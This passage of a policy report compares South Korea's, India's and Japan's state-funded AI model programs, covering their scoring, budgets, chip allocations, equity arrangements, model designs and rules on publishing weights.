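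If the ministry had given the best AAII score the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with about 79 points, narrowly ahead of LG with about 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated instead. Both this method and the one the ministry used are ordinary ways to combine marks, but the choice between them was enough to decide which company stayed in.

The ministry also considered whether Motif's high score came from tuning the model to the index's tests, as some people in the industry suspected a team of doing. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The ministry dismissed this explanation and left the matter out of the scoring.

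### What the scoring rewards

The second round favoured companies that already had customers, products and partners. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had outstanding technology but scored lower on usability and practical application. The experts praised Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and for working with FuriosaAI on Korean chips. SK Telecom earned credit for a model that already ran in large commercial services, and LG for its plans to work with international organisations. A research company with fewer than 30 people and no portal or phone network would have struggled to match any of this within six months.

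Kan and colleagues call Motif's elimination baffling and complain that nobody outside the process knows what tasks the users tried or how they judged the results. The tests were not blind, so well-known companies may have had an advantage. The experts also graded teams on criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which could easily favour large companies. Kan and colleagues heard that some reviewers feared Motif's technology might leave the country through foreign investors, which would be an odd concern because anyone abroad could already download the model.

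The ministry has a reasonable case for looking beyond the benchmarks, since a government that wants hospitals, factories and agencies to adopt a model should care whether people find it useful. Several Korean academics want the international index to count for less. According to 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using the index as a pass mark or giving it a weight of 20 to 30%. Otherwise, Lee argued, the national budget would be spent optimising for a foreign leaderboard. Lee also wanted the ministry to replace impressions of usability with figures that others could reproduce, such as response times and the cost of running the model. This would answer the objection about secrecy without making the contest purely a test of capability.

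Members of the public had little influence on the outcome, according to Ryu. A new public panel accounted for 10 of the 25 user points, and expert users accounted for the other 15. About 1,400 people applied to join the panel. The ministry chose 200 of them at random, and 185 completed the evaluation, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

South Korea has more teams that can train a large model than remain in the competition. Motif, which developed the country's highest-scoring model, lost state support through the competition, but it still exists and its model is still available. Ryu said in August that Motif could apply to other government programs but would get no special help. Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave the country to find money and chips.

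### The third round, and services for the public

The three remaining teams each receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the third round, up from 768 in the second. Renting them for six months costs about 40 billion won per team. The ministry originally expected to name two finalists by the end of 2026, but has moved the decision to February 2027. In October it was still discussing the scoring rules with the teams.

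The government is also trying to get Koreans to use domestic models. On 15 December 2026 it plans to launch "AI for all", a set of free chatbots and agents that can connect to government systems, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). SK Telecom, KT and Kakao lead the three teams that built the services. KT and Kakao both failed to enter the model competition in 2025, so losing in the competition has not prevented companies from getting other public contracts.

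The ministry's budget proposal for 2027 allocated 250 billion won to the services, including rent for about 2,000 B200 GPUs, and officials expect that to be enough for 10 million users a day. The services face strong competition from ChatGPT, which about 91% of AI app users in South Korea used in October 2026, according to figures in 안 (2026), *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*.

After the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, industry figures and academics urged the government to also buy Korean AI to create early demand, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 3 December 2026).

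The government is also planning a cybersecurity model for public agencies. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, said in July that developers could make one by fine-tuning existing Korean models on security data and examples of software flaws. Lee (2026) reports in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* that public agencies would start using it before the end of 2026 and that private companies might follow.

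If fine-tuning can turn a current Korean model into a good finder of software flaws, as Bae plans, then anyone with suitable data and enough chips could try the same with the published weights, without the government's permission. An attacker could use the resulting model as readily as a defender could.

### The frontier program

In the same July briefing, Bae said the competition would not be enough. Korean developers were receiving the equivalent of 500 to 735 GPUs in support. A model comparable to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose April preview had alarmed the ministry, would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

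On 2 October Ryu announced a separate "frontier AI" program with 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of public money, about ten times the estimated budget of the whole competition, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, and the remaining 800 billion won for training data. Over four-fifths of the money would go on hardware from a single American supplier. The program is meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI, but it would increase its reliance on imported chips, at least until Korean designers can offer something comparable.

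The data budget should buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality material, according to 서. SK Telecom's consortium used ten times as much to pre-train A.X K1, so the winners will need to find most of their data elsewhere.

The government supported the competition with grants and loans of chips, but this time it will buy shares. Ryu said the public could then share in any profits. Companies must also bring in private money. 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* that the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described a plan for 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors at a National Assembly hearing on 23 October. If the state and private investors bought shares in one company on equal terms, the state would own just under a third of it. Canada's stake in Cohere, by comparison, is below 5%.

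The goal has not become more ambitious as funding has grown. The competition began with a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. For the frontier program, Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies and that Korea could instead aim to come close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

In the autumn, the government had still not decided whether to set up a special company for the project, which firm would lead it, or whether foreigners could invest. In an October opinion column, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, 유 (2026) complained that companies could not tell how the government would choose among them or what they would gain by taking part. On 18 November, Um Yeol, who heads AI policy at the ministry, said officials were still discussing what exactly to support.

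Funding for the frontier program now looks fairly secure. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. 김 reported the next day that the AI budget was 9.4 trillion won, the same rounded figure the ministry had requested in September. With that total roughly unchanged, the Assembly could not have cut the frontier program heavily without raising other AI spending by a similar amount.

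The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients around February 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Work is due to start in March.

### Whether the two programs duplicate each other

The government now intends to name the competition's two finalists at about the same time as the recipients of a separate frontier AI program. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites two critics who doubt that it needs both programs. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that if the frontier program succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model instead of the finalists'. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the competition also began as an attempt to build a frontier model. Choi wants the ministry to set out what the new program should achieve,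 consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for datasets.

The ministry replies that the programs serve different needs. Bae argues that many industries need a model suited to their own requirements for cost, speed and security, and that a large frontier model would often suit them poorly. The frontier program would deal with cyber threats and scientific problems that earlier models could not solve. The ministry also expects the new program to draw on people and techniques from the competition. The two finalists may join the frontier project or concentrate on models for particular industries.

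Bae is right that a smaller model can be the better choice for a factory or a bank, but a frontier developer could also supply smaller models by distilling its large one. Bae's testimony in October also weakens the claim that the programs are naturally separate. The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the competition's two finalists, but decided against it because each would have received more than 10,000 GPUs, which could have looked like favouritism. For the same reason, it decided to choose companies through a separate call for applicants and to buy shares instead of giving grants. The split therefore owes at least as much to the politics of public funding as to any difference between the models.

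Keeping the competition going would cost relatively little. Renting 1,000 GPUs for each of the two finalists throughout 2027 would cost about 160 billion won at current rates, or 3 to 4% of the frontier budget. Duplication is a bigger problem for staffing than for funding. Um said that a small number of top researchers lead the field, and two national programs could easily end up competing for them.

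One clear advantage of a separate call is that it gives another chance to teams the competition turned away. Ryu promised a fair chance to start-ups and to companies outside the final two, which should include Motif and Naver. But the ministry is considering giving some priority to the finalists, who entered on the understanding that winning would bring further support throughout 2027. The more priority they get, the more the August scoring will affect a program ten times as large.

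### Whether the frontier models must be open

The government has not announced a requirement that the frontier program's models be open. Ryu described the financing, the selection process and the performance the ministry wants, but did not list publishing the weights as a condition. The goal of matching Chinese open models concerns capability, so a closed model could meet it.

Some of the government's other statements point towards tighter control. Ryu called the planned model a national security and strategic asset. Bae said in July that governments would increasingly seek to control frontier models, which he compared to nuclear weapons, and predicted that China might stop releasing its best ones. Investors who have put in 11 trillion won will also want a return, and it is harder to charge for a model that anyone can download. But open release was central to the competition, and Korean companies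 that expected to build on the national models would object to losing open access.

The rules for applicants and the investment contracts will be the government's best chance to settle whether the model's weights are released. As a large shareholder, it could ask for a say over release before the company trains anything, and could use it to publish the model or to keep the weights private under an international agreement. It has no such control over Motif 3, A.X K2 or the other models that the teams published in July.

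## India's subsidised model builders

India keeps adding model builders to its national program, while South Korea drops some from its own in each round. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, gives developers cheap access to AI chips and takes a claim on shares in the companies it picks to build foundation models. By August 2026 it was backing 20 model projects, run by start-ups, established companies and a university-led consortium.

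### Cheap chips in exchange for shares

The mission has 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion) to spend over five years, according to the government briefing *Democratising AI in India* (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The budget also has to cover datasets, fellowships and teaching labs. South Korea plans to spend almost three times as much on its frontier program alone.

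Most of the help for model builders comes from a shared pool of GPUs. The mission first aimed for about 10,000 GPUs but had more than 38,000 by February 2026, along with 1,050 TPUs (Google's AI chips). 김 reported in ZDNet Korea that it had passed 45,000 GPUs by June. Developers pay 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) per GPU-hour, which the Press Information Bureau puts at nearly a third of the global average. The government is also setting up a separate, secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic" uses, according to the bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026).

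In January 2025 the mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models and received 506. It had chosen 12 organisations by February 2026 and 20 projects by August. The first 12 included the start-ups Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, the BharatGen consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, and a laboratory of the IT company Tech Mahindra.

Not all of the 20 are building general-purpose language models. Abhishek Singh, the mission's chief executive, said in 2025 that 43 of the more than 500 proposals were for large language models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. CNAS lists 11 Indian projects of any kind, so its index probably leaves out some of the builders the mission supports.

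The government's support is part grant and part investment. In return for the investment, a company issues the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must later turn into shares. The company doesn't have to repay them in cash, and the two sides can wait for private investors to set a share price in a later funding round. According to the Free Press Journal, an official told The Economic Times that the state had to get something of value for its support even when it had not invested cash.

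Published figures differ on how much of the computing cost the mission pays. The Press Information Bureau says up to 25% of computing costs, and the Free Press Journal says up to 40% of GPU costs. Two awards allow a rough check. Sarvam received a subsidy of 98.68 crore rupees for 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs over six months, or about 55 rupees per GPU-hour. Users of the pool pay another 65 rupees, which brings the total to about 120 rupees. The computing that Soket received was also valued at about 120 rupees per GPU-hour, so that is probably the full price. If so, the mission paid a little under half of Sarvam's bill and all of Soket's.

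### Soket's $27 million round

Soket AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2019, has about 20 employees. It turned to building its own model after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but struggled to raise money because investors preferred applications that used existing models. Its chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, told TechCrunch that nobody had believed India could build its own model, 김 reported.

At the start of December 2026 Soket announced a seed round of $27 million, led by the IndiaAI Mission. The state supplied $21 million of it, mostly in kind:

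| Part of the round | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing: 1,536 H100 GPUs for a year | $17.6 million |
| Data storage | $1.8 million |
| Cash from the state | $1.6 million |
| Private investors | $6 million |

The private investors included Bajaj Finance, Pennant Technologies, Finvolve and India Accelerator, according to Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026). Assuming they all paid in cash, Soket received at most $7.6 million in cash, or 28% of the announced $27 million.

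Sixty percent of the state's contribution (about $12.6 million) will convert into shares, and the rest is a grant. The size of the government's stake therefore depends partly on how it values the computing time it provides. It seems to have used the full price of about 120 rupees per GPU-hour. At the discounted rate of 65 rupees, the computing would have counted for only about $9.5 million.

Soket says its model is for sectors such as banking, defence and cybersecurity, where customers worry about sending data to foreign services. It is working with organisations in some of these fields but has no paying customers yet, according to *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 中财网.

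### Sarvam: from a French base to its own models

As of mid-2025, Sarvam AI, also in Bengaluru, had received the mission's largest single subsidy. Its 4,096 GPUs were more than the roughly 3,000 that Kan and colleagues estimate South Korea rented for three of its teams in the first round of its competition.

Sarvam's first release after the mission's call for proposals was Sarvam-M, in May 2025. Sarvam adapted it from a 24-billion-parameter base model by the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* catalogue page. Sarvam was then building on another developer's model, much as AI Singapore was.

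Nine months later, Sarvam presented two models of its own at the India AI Impact Summit on 18 February and promised to release both, according to *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (Padmanabhan, 2026). *Sarvam releases 30B and 105B LLMs under Apache 2.0* (Open Source For You, 2026) reported that the company published the weights in March under the Apache 2.0 licence. People can download them from Hugging Face or AIKosh, the mission's library of models and datasets.

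| | Sarvam-30B | Sarvam-105B | Soket's EKA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 30 billion | 105 billion | 26.3 billion |
| Active parameters | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion | 6.5 trillion |
| Weights published | March 2026 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Both Sarvam models are mixture-of-experts models with 128 experts. The 30B model sends each token to six of them, while the 105B model uses eight, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A language model stores some intermediate results for every token it processes, so longer texts need more memory. To limit this, parts of the 30B model's network share the stored results, while the 105B model compresses them, which saves more memory on long documents.

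Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both models from scratch in India on the mission's chips. The pre-training data included code, web pages, mathematics and text in many languages, with a substantial share for the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam also generated synthetic data to fill gaps. It then fine-tuned the models on selected prompts and answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A program could check the answers to mathematics and coding tasks.

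Developers had trouble running the models at first. The models were not available in GGUF, the file format that the program llama.cpp uses to run models on people's own computers, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction*. vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, also had limited support for them. On its model card for the 105B model, Sarvam AI told vLLM users to install the program from source code or apply a patch. Users also had to change a setting to keep the server from freezing and crashing. Sudipta Biswas, a co-founder of Floworks, said open models need to come ready-packaged for more people to use them.

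These problems would deter a casual user more than a skilled team, and some were temporary. By the end of the year, Soket had run Sarvam-30B on both vLLM and a rival program, SGLang, to compare its speed with EKA-1's.

Sarvam has since raised far more from private investors than it received from the state. The Indian IT company HCLTech led the first part of a planned $300 million round, which raised $234 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. The Free Press Journal reported that the government's debentures would probably convert into a stake of 1–2% during the round. That stake would be worth $15–30 million, compared with about $11 million for the original subsidy. Either the government gets its shares at a discount or Sarvam has received more support since.

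In November 2026 critics asked whether Sarvam, which had received cheap GPUs to build Indian models, should make money from foreign ones. The company had announced a service that would run other developers' open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate but put more of the blame on policy, arguing that India has backed a few chosen companies without building the wider industry those companies need.

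### EKA-1 and the other new models

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which runs the mission, unveiled Soket's EKA-1 on 3 November 2026. It presented two much smaller models the same day, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, and promoted all three for secure, offline use, according to webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026). The start-up ZenteiQ built the Dhīr models for science and research, according to the Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026).

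EKA-1 is about the size of Sarvam-30B but has an unusual design that speeds up long answers. In most language models, many layers use attention, a mechanism that looks back over all the earlier tokens, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. Only 6 of EKA-1's 52 layers use attention. Another 23 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size, and the remaining 23 contain the experts. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* found that the time per token rose by only 23% as answers grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, EKA-1 produced text about three times as fast as Sarvam-30B. This speed matters most for AI agents, which can write tens of thousands of tokens during one task.

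The final training run took about 794,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 896 H100s, or roughly 37 days if all ran continuously. 김 puts its cost at $2–3 million, and that of the whole project, including earlier experiments, at $10–12 million. At 120 rupees per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost about $1 million, so Soket may have used a commercial price for the chips or included other expenses.

So most of the budget went on working out what to train. Soket tried more than 200 versions of just the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The total budget is close to the $15 million that Kan and colleagues estimate for the computing for South Korea's Motif 3, which has about twelve times as many parameters as EKA-1.

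Soket has not finished training EKA-1. It has fine-tuned the model on examples but has not completed reinforcement learning, and it will publish safety results only after that.

BharatGen, the IIT Bombay consortium, has a broader brief than the start-ups. The government expects it to build models for researchers, companies and public services, ranging "from billions to trillions of parameters". Its Param2-17B is at the small end of that range. At least one other developer, Soket, has run Param2-17B, using vLLM for speed tests. SGLang did not support the model natively.

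Another start-up, Chariot, released a family of models in November. The largest has 10.7 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, and the smallest can run on a phone. The models cover English and ten Indian languages. Sarvam had released two larger foundation models eight months earlier, although *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) calls Chariot's models India's first homegrown ones.

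### Do the models serve Indian languages better?

Sarvam and Soket have made AI models cheaper to use in Indian languages. Tokenizers designed around English often break Indian scripts into many small pieces, sometimes single bytes. A request can then use several times as many tokens as it would in English, which makes it slower and more expensive. Sarvam designed its tokenizer for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, which use 12 scripts. On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, Soket's tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens than Sarvam-105B's and 69% fewer than that of Alibaba's Qwen3.

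Evidence on the quality of the models' answers is mixed. Sarvam AI translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and had Google's Gemini 3 compare its models' answers with those of other models. Sarvam-105B won 90% of the comparisons on average and Sarvam-30B won 89%. But Sarvam designed the test, and translated English questions are a weak test of a model's knowledge of India.

Soket's comparison is less favourable to both companies. On MILU, an Indian-language benchmark, EKA-1 scored 49.9% and Sarvam-30B 48.3%, while Google's Gemma 4, an open model of similar size, scored 69.6%. Soket had no reason to exaggerate Google's lead over its own product. Both results can be right, because Gemini scored fluency, use of the correct script and length as well as usefulness, so a model could write more natural Tamil than its rivals and still answer fewer questions correctly. An Indian agency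 that wants correct answers may be better off with Gemma 4, which it can also run on its own servers.

### Who decides what gets published

The main Indian models are open partly because people complained. In mid-2025 Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised model stayed closed when privately funded start-ups could publish their work. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the company was giving up equity in exchange for computing power, and pointed to its promises to build services in the public interest and make AI cheaper to run in India. His co-founder Vivek Raghavan then told The Economic Times that Sarvam would open-source the models. Singh said the government-sponsored language models would all be publicly available, according to Outlook Business.

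Singh's statement set a general policy but did not make clear whether recipients have a contractual duty to publish. Kumar's reply suggests that Sarvam, at least, did not start with one, since he could otherwise have cited it in answering Chopra. Openness in India therefore looks more like a public commitment by the government and the companies than a firm legal condition, although later contracts may be stricter. South Korea's competition, by contrast, had open release built into its rules, according to Kan and colleagues.

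The companies also seem to decide how much to publish. Soket AI lists only the finished model and the tokenizer in its release. It describes its 13-trillion-token training dataset but does not include the data, the training code or the base model from before fine-tuning. Sarvam offers the weights of its finished models and the prompts from its language test, but describes its training data only in general terms. Neither company is as open as the Swiss developers of Apertus.

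Withholding the base model makes it harder for others to build on the model. Developers who want to teach a model a new language usually prefer to start from the base, because fine-tuning has already trained particular behaviours into the finished version. Sarvam-M could be built this way because Mistral had published a base model. Another start-up could not do the same with EKA-1, though it could still retrain the finished version. Anyone who wants to remove the model's safeguards could also retrain that version, so keeping the base private does little to prevent misuse.

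CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India* notes that some observers question whether a model can be sovereign if anyone in the world can download it. India gave up control over who else may use the model when Sarvam published the weights, but the model is still sovereign if the term only means that no foreign supplier can cut India off.

The government could still influence future releases, mainly through the GPUs. A 1–2% stake would give it almost no voting power at Sarvam, but it could make publication a condition of the next GPU allocation, or forbid publication if India joined an agreement that required a ban.

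That influence will weaken as the companies find other money, which could happen soon at Soket. It wants to release a 120-billion-parameter model in the first quarter of 2027 and to build one with more than a trillion parameters in the second half of the year. If the larger model had the same proportion of active parameters as EKA-1 and were trained on the same number of tokens, its final run would take about 30 million GPU-hours, more than twice what the mission gave Soket for a whole year. Soket is negotiating with investors for more than $200 million, according to 中财网. If it spends that on chips from a commercial supplier, the mission will have much less say over whether the model's weights are published.

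## Japan's grants and its single national company

Since February 2024, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has helped many AI developers pay for computing. In June 2026 it announced that one company, Noetra, would build a national foundation model with about one trillion yen ($6.1 billion) of public money over five years. NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, runs both programs. The grants continue, but METI now directs them to specialised models, robots and data, and leaves the general-purpose base model to Noetra.

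### Grants for many teams

The grant program, GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), is a plain subsidy, whereas India takes a claim on its developers' shares. For specialised models, the state pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller one's, according to the 2026 terms in METI's *「ＧＥＮＩＡＣ」の今後の公募に関する検討状況について* (2025). Individual projects have no funding ceiling, but each round has its own budget. Projects normally last six months, or up to a year if the team trains a model from scratch and tests it with a customer.

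Many of the teams are small and work on narrow problems. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* includes companies building models for the anime industry, pharmaceutical work, real-time speech and reading irregular forms. Some teams start from the weights of foreign models. For example, two companies built a tourism model on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to NEDO's *観光業向け多言語LLM開発・事業成果概要*.

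GENIAC recipients must share what they learned, as far as they can, in blog posts or talks. METI states that this need not include datasets, code or weights, so each developer decides how much to release. A team earns extra points in the selection for trying its model with a customer, and more if the customer is abroad. METI therefore puts more emphasis on adoption than on openness.

### What the developers release

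The most open of the Japanese models comes from LLM-jp, a project of researchers from several universities led by the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute. According to NII, Japan's education ministry funds the work, and the team trains on ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer. The latest series, LLM-jp-4, has an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters.

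NII trained both LLM-jp-4 models from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens, slightly more than SK Telecom's consortium used for A.X K1. It published the training corpus, tokenizer and development recipe along with the weights, according to ABCI's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*. It also released the base versions, unlike Soket in India, which withheld its own. This makes LLM-jp-4 about as open as Switzerland's Apertus.

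The Swallow models, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and the state research institute AIST, are cheaper to develop because they are mostly foreign open models trained further on Japanese text. A Swallow model built on Llama is therefore subject to Meta's licence conditions.

Companies keep more of their work private. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, develops the PLaMo models. Its subsidiary Preferred Elements received GENIAC support to build a 100-billion-parameter model and test pre-training a trillion-parameter model. It planned to publish the smaller model's pre-trained weights while selling API access and licences, according to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. In June 2026 Preferred Networks launched PLaMo 3.0 Prime for corporate users at less than half the price of comparable models from OpenAI and other foreign competitors, according to Asia Times.

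SoftBank's AI subsidiary, SB Intuitions, published a 465-billion-parameter model called Sarashina2-8x70B in 2024. LLM-jp's catalogue of Japanese models lists the model's licence as non-commercial, so a manufacturer could test it but not use it in a product.

| Model | Developer | What the developer releases or planned to release |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8B and 32B | NII | Weights under Apache 2.0, training corpus, tokenizer and recipe |
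| 100B model from the PLaMo developer | Preferred Elements | Pre-trained weights and some code; API access and licences for sale |
| Sarashina2-8x70B | SB Intuitions | Weights for non-commercial use |
| Business models of up to 10B and 50B | ABEJA | Some code and models; post-trained versions stay private |

The ABEJA entry comes from a project summary by NEDO. A Japanese company that wants a large general-purpose model for commercial use has few domestic choices in this list, because the freely licensed models are small.

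### One bid for the whole project

METI's second program, FRONTia, aims to produce a multimodal foundation model, one that handles images, video and sound as well as text. The model is intended as a base for AI that controls robots and factories, which METI calls "physical AI".

NEDO's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), was open for about four weeks in March and April. Every bidder had to cover the entire project, from the language model to its use in robots, along with a parallel research program. This rule favoured large consortia over small teams like those GENIAC supports, and NEDO chose only one project, a joint bid by Noetra and AIST.

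Noetra's core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. According to the joint launch statement of 16 July, the company has 44 investors in total, including steelmakers, banks, robot manufacturers and several companies with their own AI models, such as Preferred Networks, Rakuten and Sakana AI. Unlike South Korea, which made its developers compete with one another, Japan has brought many of its developers into one company as shareholders.

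Most of Noetra's engineers are on secondment from these companies and AIST. Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers on the development side in the first year, according to GENIAC (2026). AIST leads the research side, which covers five areas, including robotics and AI agents. The research side has directors from Japan and from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

The state is providing 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) in the first year, more than a third of the expected trillion yen. The rest is less certain. METI plans to check in quarterly and hold regular reviews, at which outside experts will decide whether to approve the next year's plan and budget. The first contract runs only until March 2028.

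NEDO is commissioning the work as a customer would, though news reports often call the money a subsidy. In its plan for the project, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, NEDO argues that no private Japanese company could easily afford the GPUs alone. It adds that foreign trade controls could create or destroy the market for such a model, which makes private investment riskier.

As the customer, the state has unusual control over the results. NEDO will own equipment that a company buys for the project if it costs at least 500,000 yen and lasts a year or more, which would include GPUs bought with the contract money. NEDO will also own most of the intellectual property. Canada's small stake in Cohere and India's debentures don't give those governments comparable control.

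### Three stages, and a late cluster

Japan's fiscal year starts in April, so fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027. Noetra's plan has three stages, and METI and NEDO have set their own targets.

| Stage | What Noetra plans to build | The state's target |
|---|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 | A reasoning model that understands Japanese, follows instructions and can power AI agents | The same basic performance as open models that Japanese companies already use |
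| By fiscal 2028 | An "omni-modal" model for text, images, video and audio | A model that can also generate training data for other developers, by March 2029 |
| By fiscal 2030 | "Real-world native" AI that understands space and physical properties | A base for company models in robotics and other physical AI, by March 2031 |

METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets Noetra a modest first target of catching up with open models before it moves on to robots and factories. According to Asia Times, Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI and other developers of advanced general-purpose models. METI will choose new benchmarks every year because any fixed target would soon be out of date.

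Noetra plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, nearly three times as many chips as South Korea wants for its frontier program. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) places the site in Sakai, near Osaka. The data centre will have 140 megawatts of capacity and could support training trillion-parameter models, according to Verdict.

But construction will not begin until April 2027, and Noetra expects to start using the cluster in June 2028. Until then it will use other providers' computing infrastructure in Japan. METI wants the weights of at least one model every fiscal year, so Noetra must deliver two before its own cluster is running. The first contract ends about three months before the cluster is due to start, so reviewers will have to decide whether to continue the project before they have seen a model trained on its most expensive equipment.

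### Who will get the weights

In their launch statement, Noetra and its core members said that the models would be "made available externally and released in stages", depending on progress in research and in practical use. This promise is vague enough to cover either an API or a download under Apache 2.0.

METI measures the project's output by the number of models whose trained weights Noetra provides, with a target of at least one a year from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030. Offering models only through an API would not meet that target. NEDO will also judge the performance of the models with shared weights in its yearly reviews, so Noetra could not pass those reviews with a stronger private model.

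Under NEDO's plan, Noetra should provide the model weights widely to developers and users in Japan. The summary of the winning bid, NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, uses the phrase 国内に公開 ("publish domestically") and describes managed publication that would serve both transparency and the competitiveness of Japanese industry. The call for proposals asked bidders to explain what they would publish and what they would protect.

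These documents describe weights that Japanese companies can download under some form of control. They neither promise nor rule out a worldwide release. Verdict reports that Nvidia expects the cluster to enable "open" multimodal models, but Nvidia, as the chip supplier, does not set the licence. The documents also omit key details, such as whether users must register, whether a foreign company's Japanese subsidiary qualifies, and whether a user may pass on an altered copy.

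The state can enforce such conditions by owning the intellectual property. Japanese law usually lets contractors keep the rights to inventions they make with public research money. NEDO has set that rule aside for Noetra's part of the project, on the grounds that the model should serve a wide range of domestic companies as shared infrastructure. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026) requires Noetra to transfer its patents to the agency free of charge, along with copyright in programs, databases and works intended for licensing to others.

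Under the same contract terms, the company behind an invention, or someone it names, can apply for an exclusive right to use it, normally for up to five years. NEDO may refuse if it gives reasons. The terms do not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether such a right could cover a whole model. Exclusive control of a model would conflict with METI's yearly release target, and companies are more likely to seek this right for particular techniques.

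Export-control law could also restrict foreign access. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, anyone who gives listed technology to a person abroad needs permission from METI's minister. Unlisted technology also needs permission in some cases where there is a risk of military use. In the call for proposals, NEDO warned bidders that these rules could apply to technology they gained through the project, and that joint research or training for foreign researchers could count as a transfer. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that Noetra had promised to open its models widely to Japanese companies while complying with a revised version of the Act.

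NEDO's documents do not specify whether Noetra's weights count as listed technology, so it is unclear whether the law limits their release. If it does, METI will decide on permits for a model it also funded.

Keeping the weights in Japan would be difficult in any case. Many of Noetra's investors have factories overseas, and METI wants Japanese companies to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040. A robot that runs a version of the model on its own hardware carries the weights to wherever the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer could encrypt them, but a determined buyer might still extract them.

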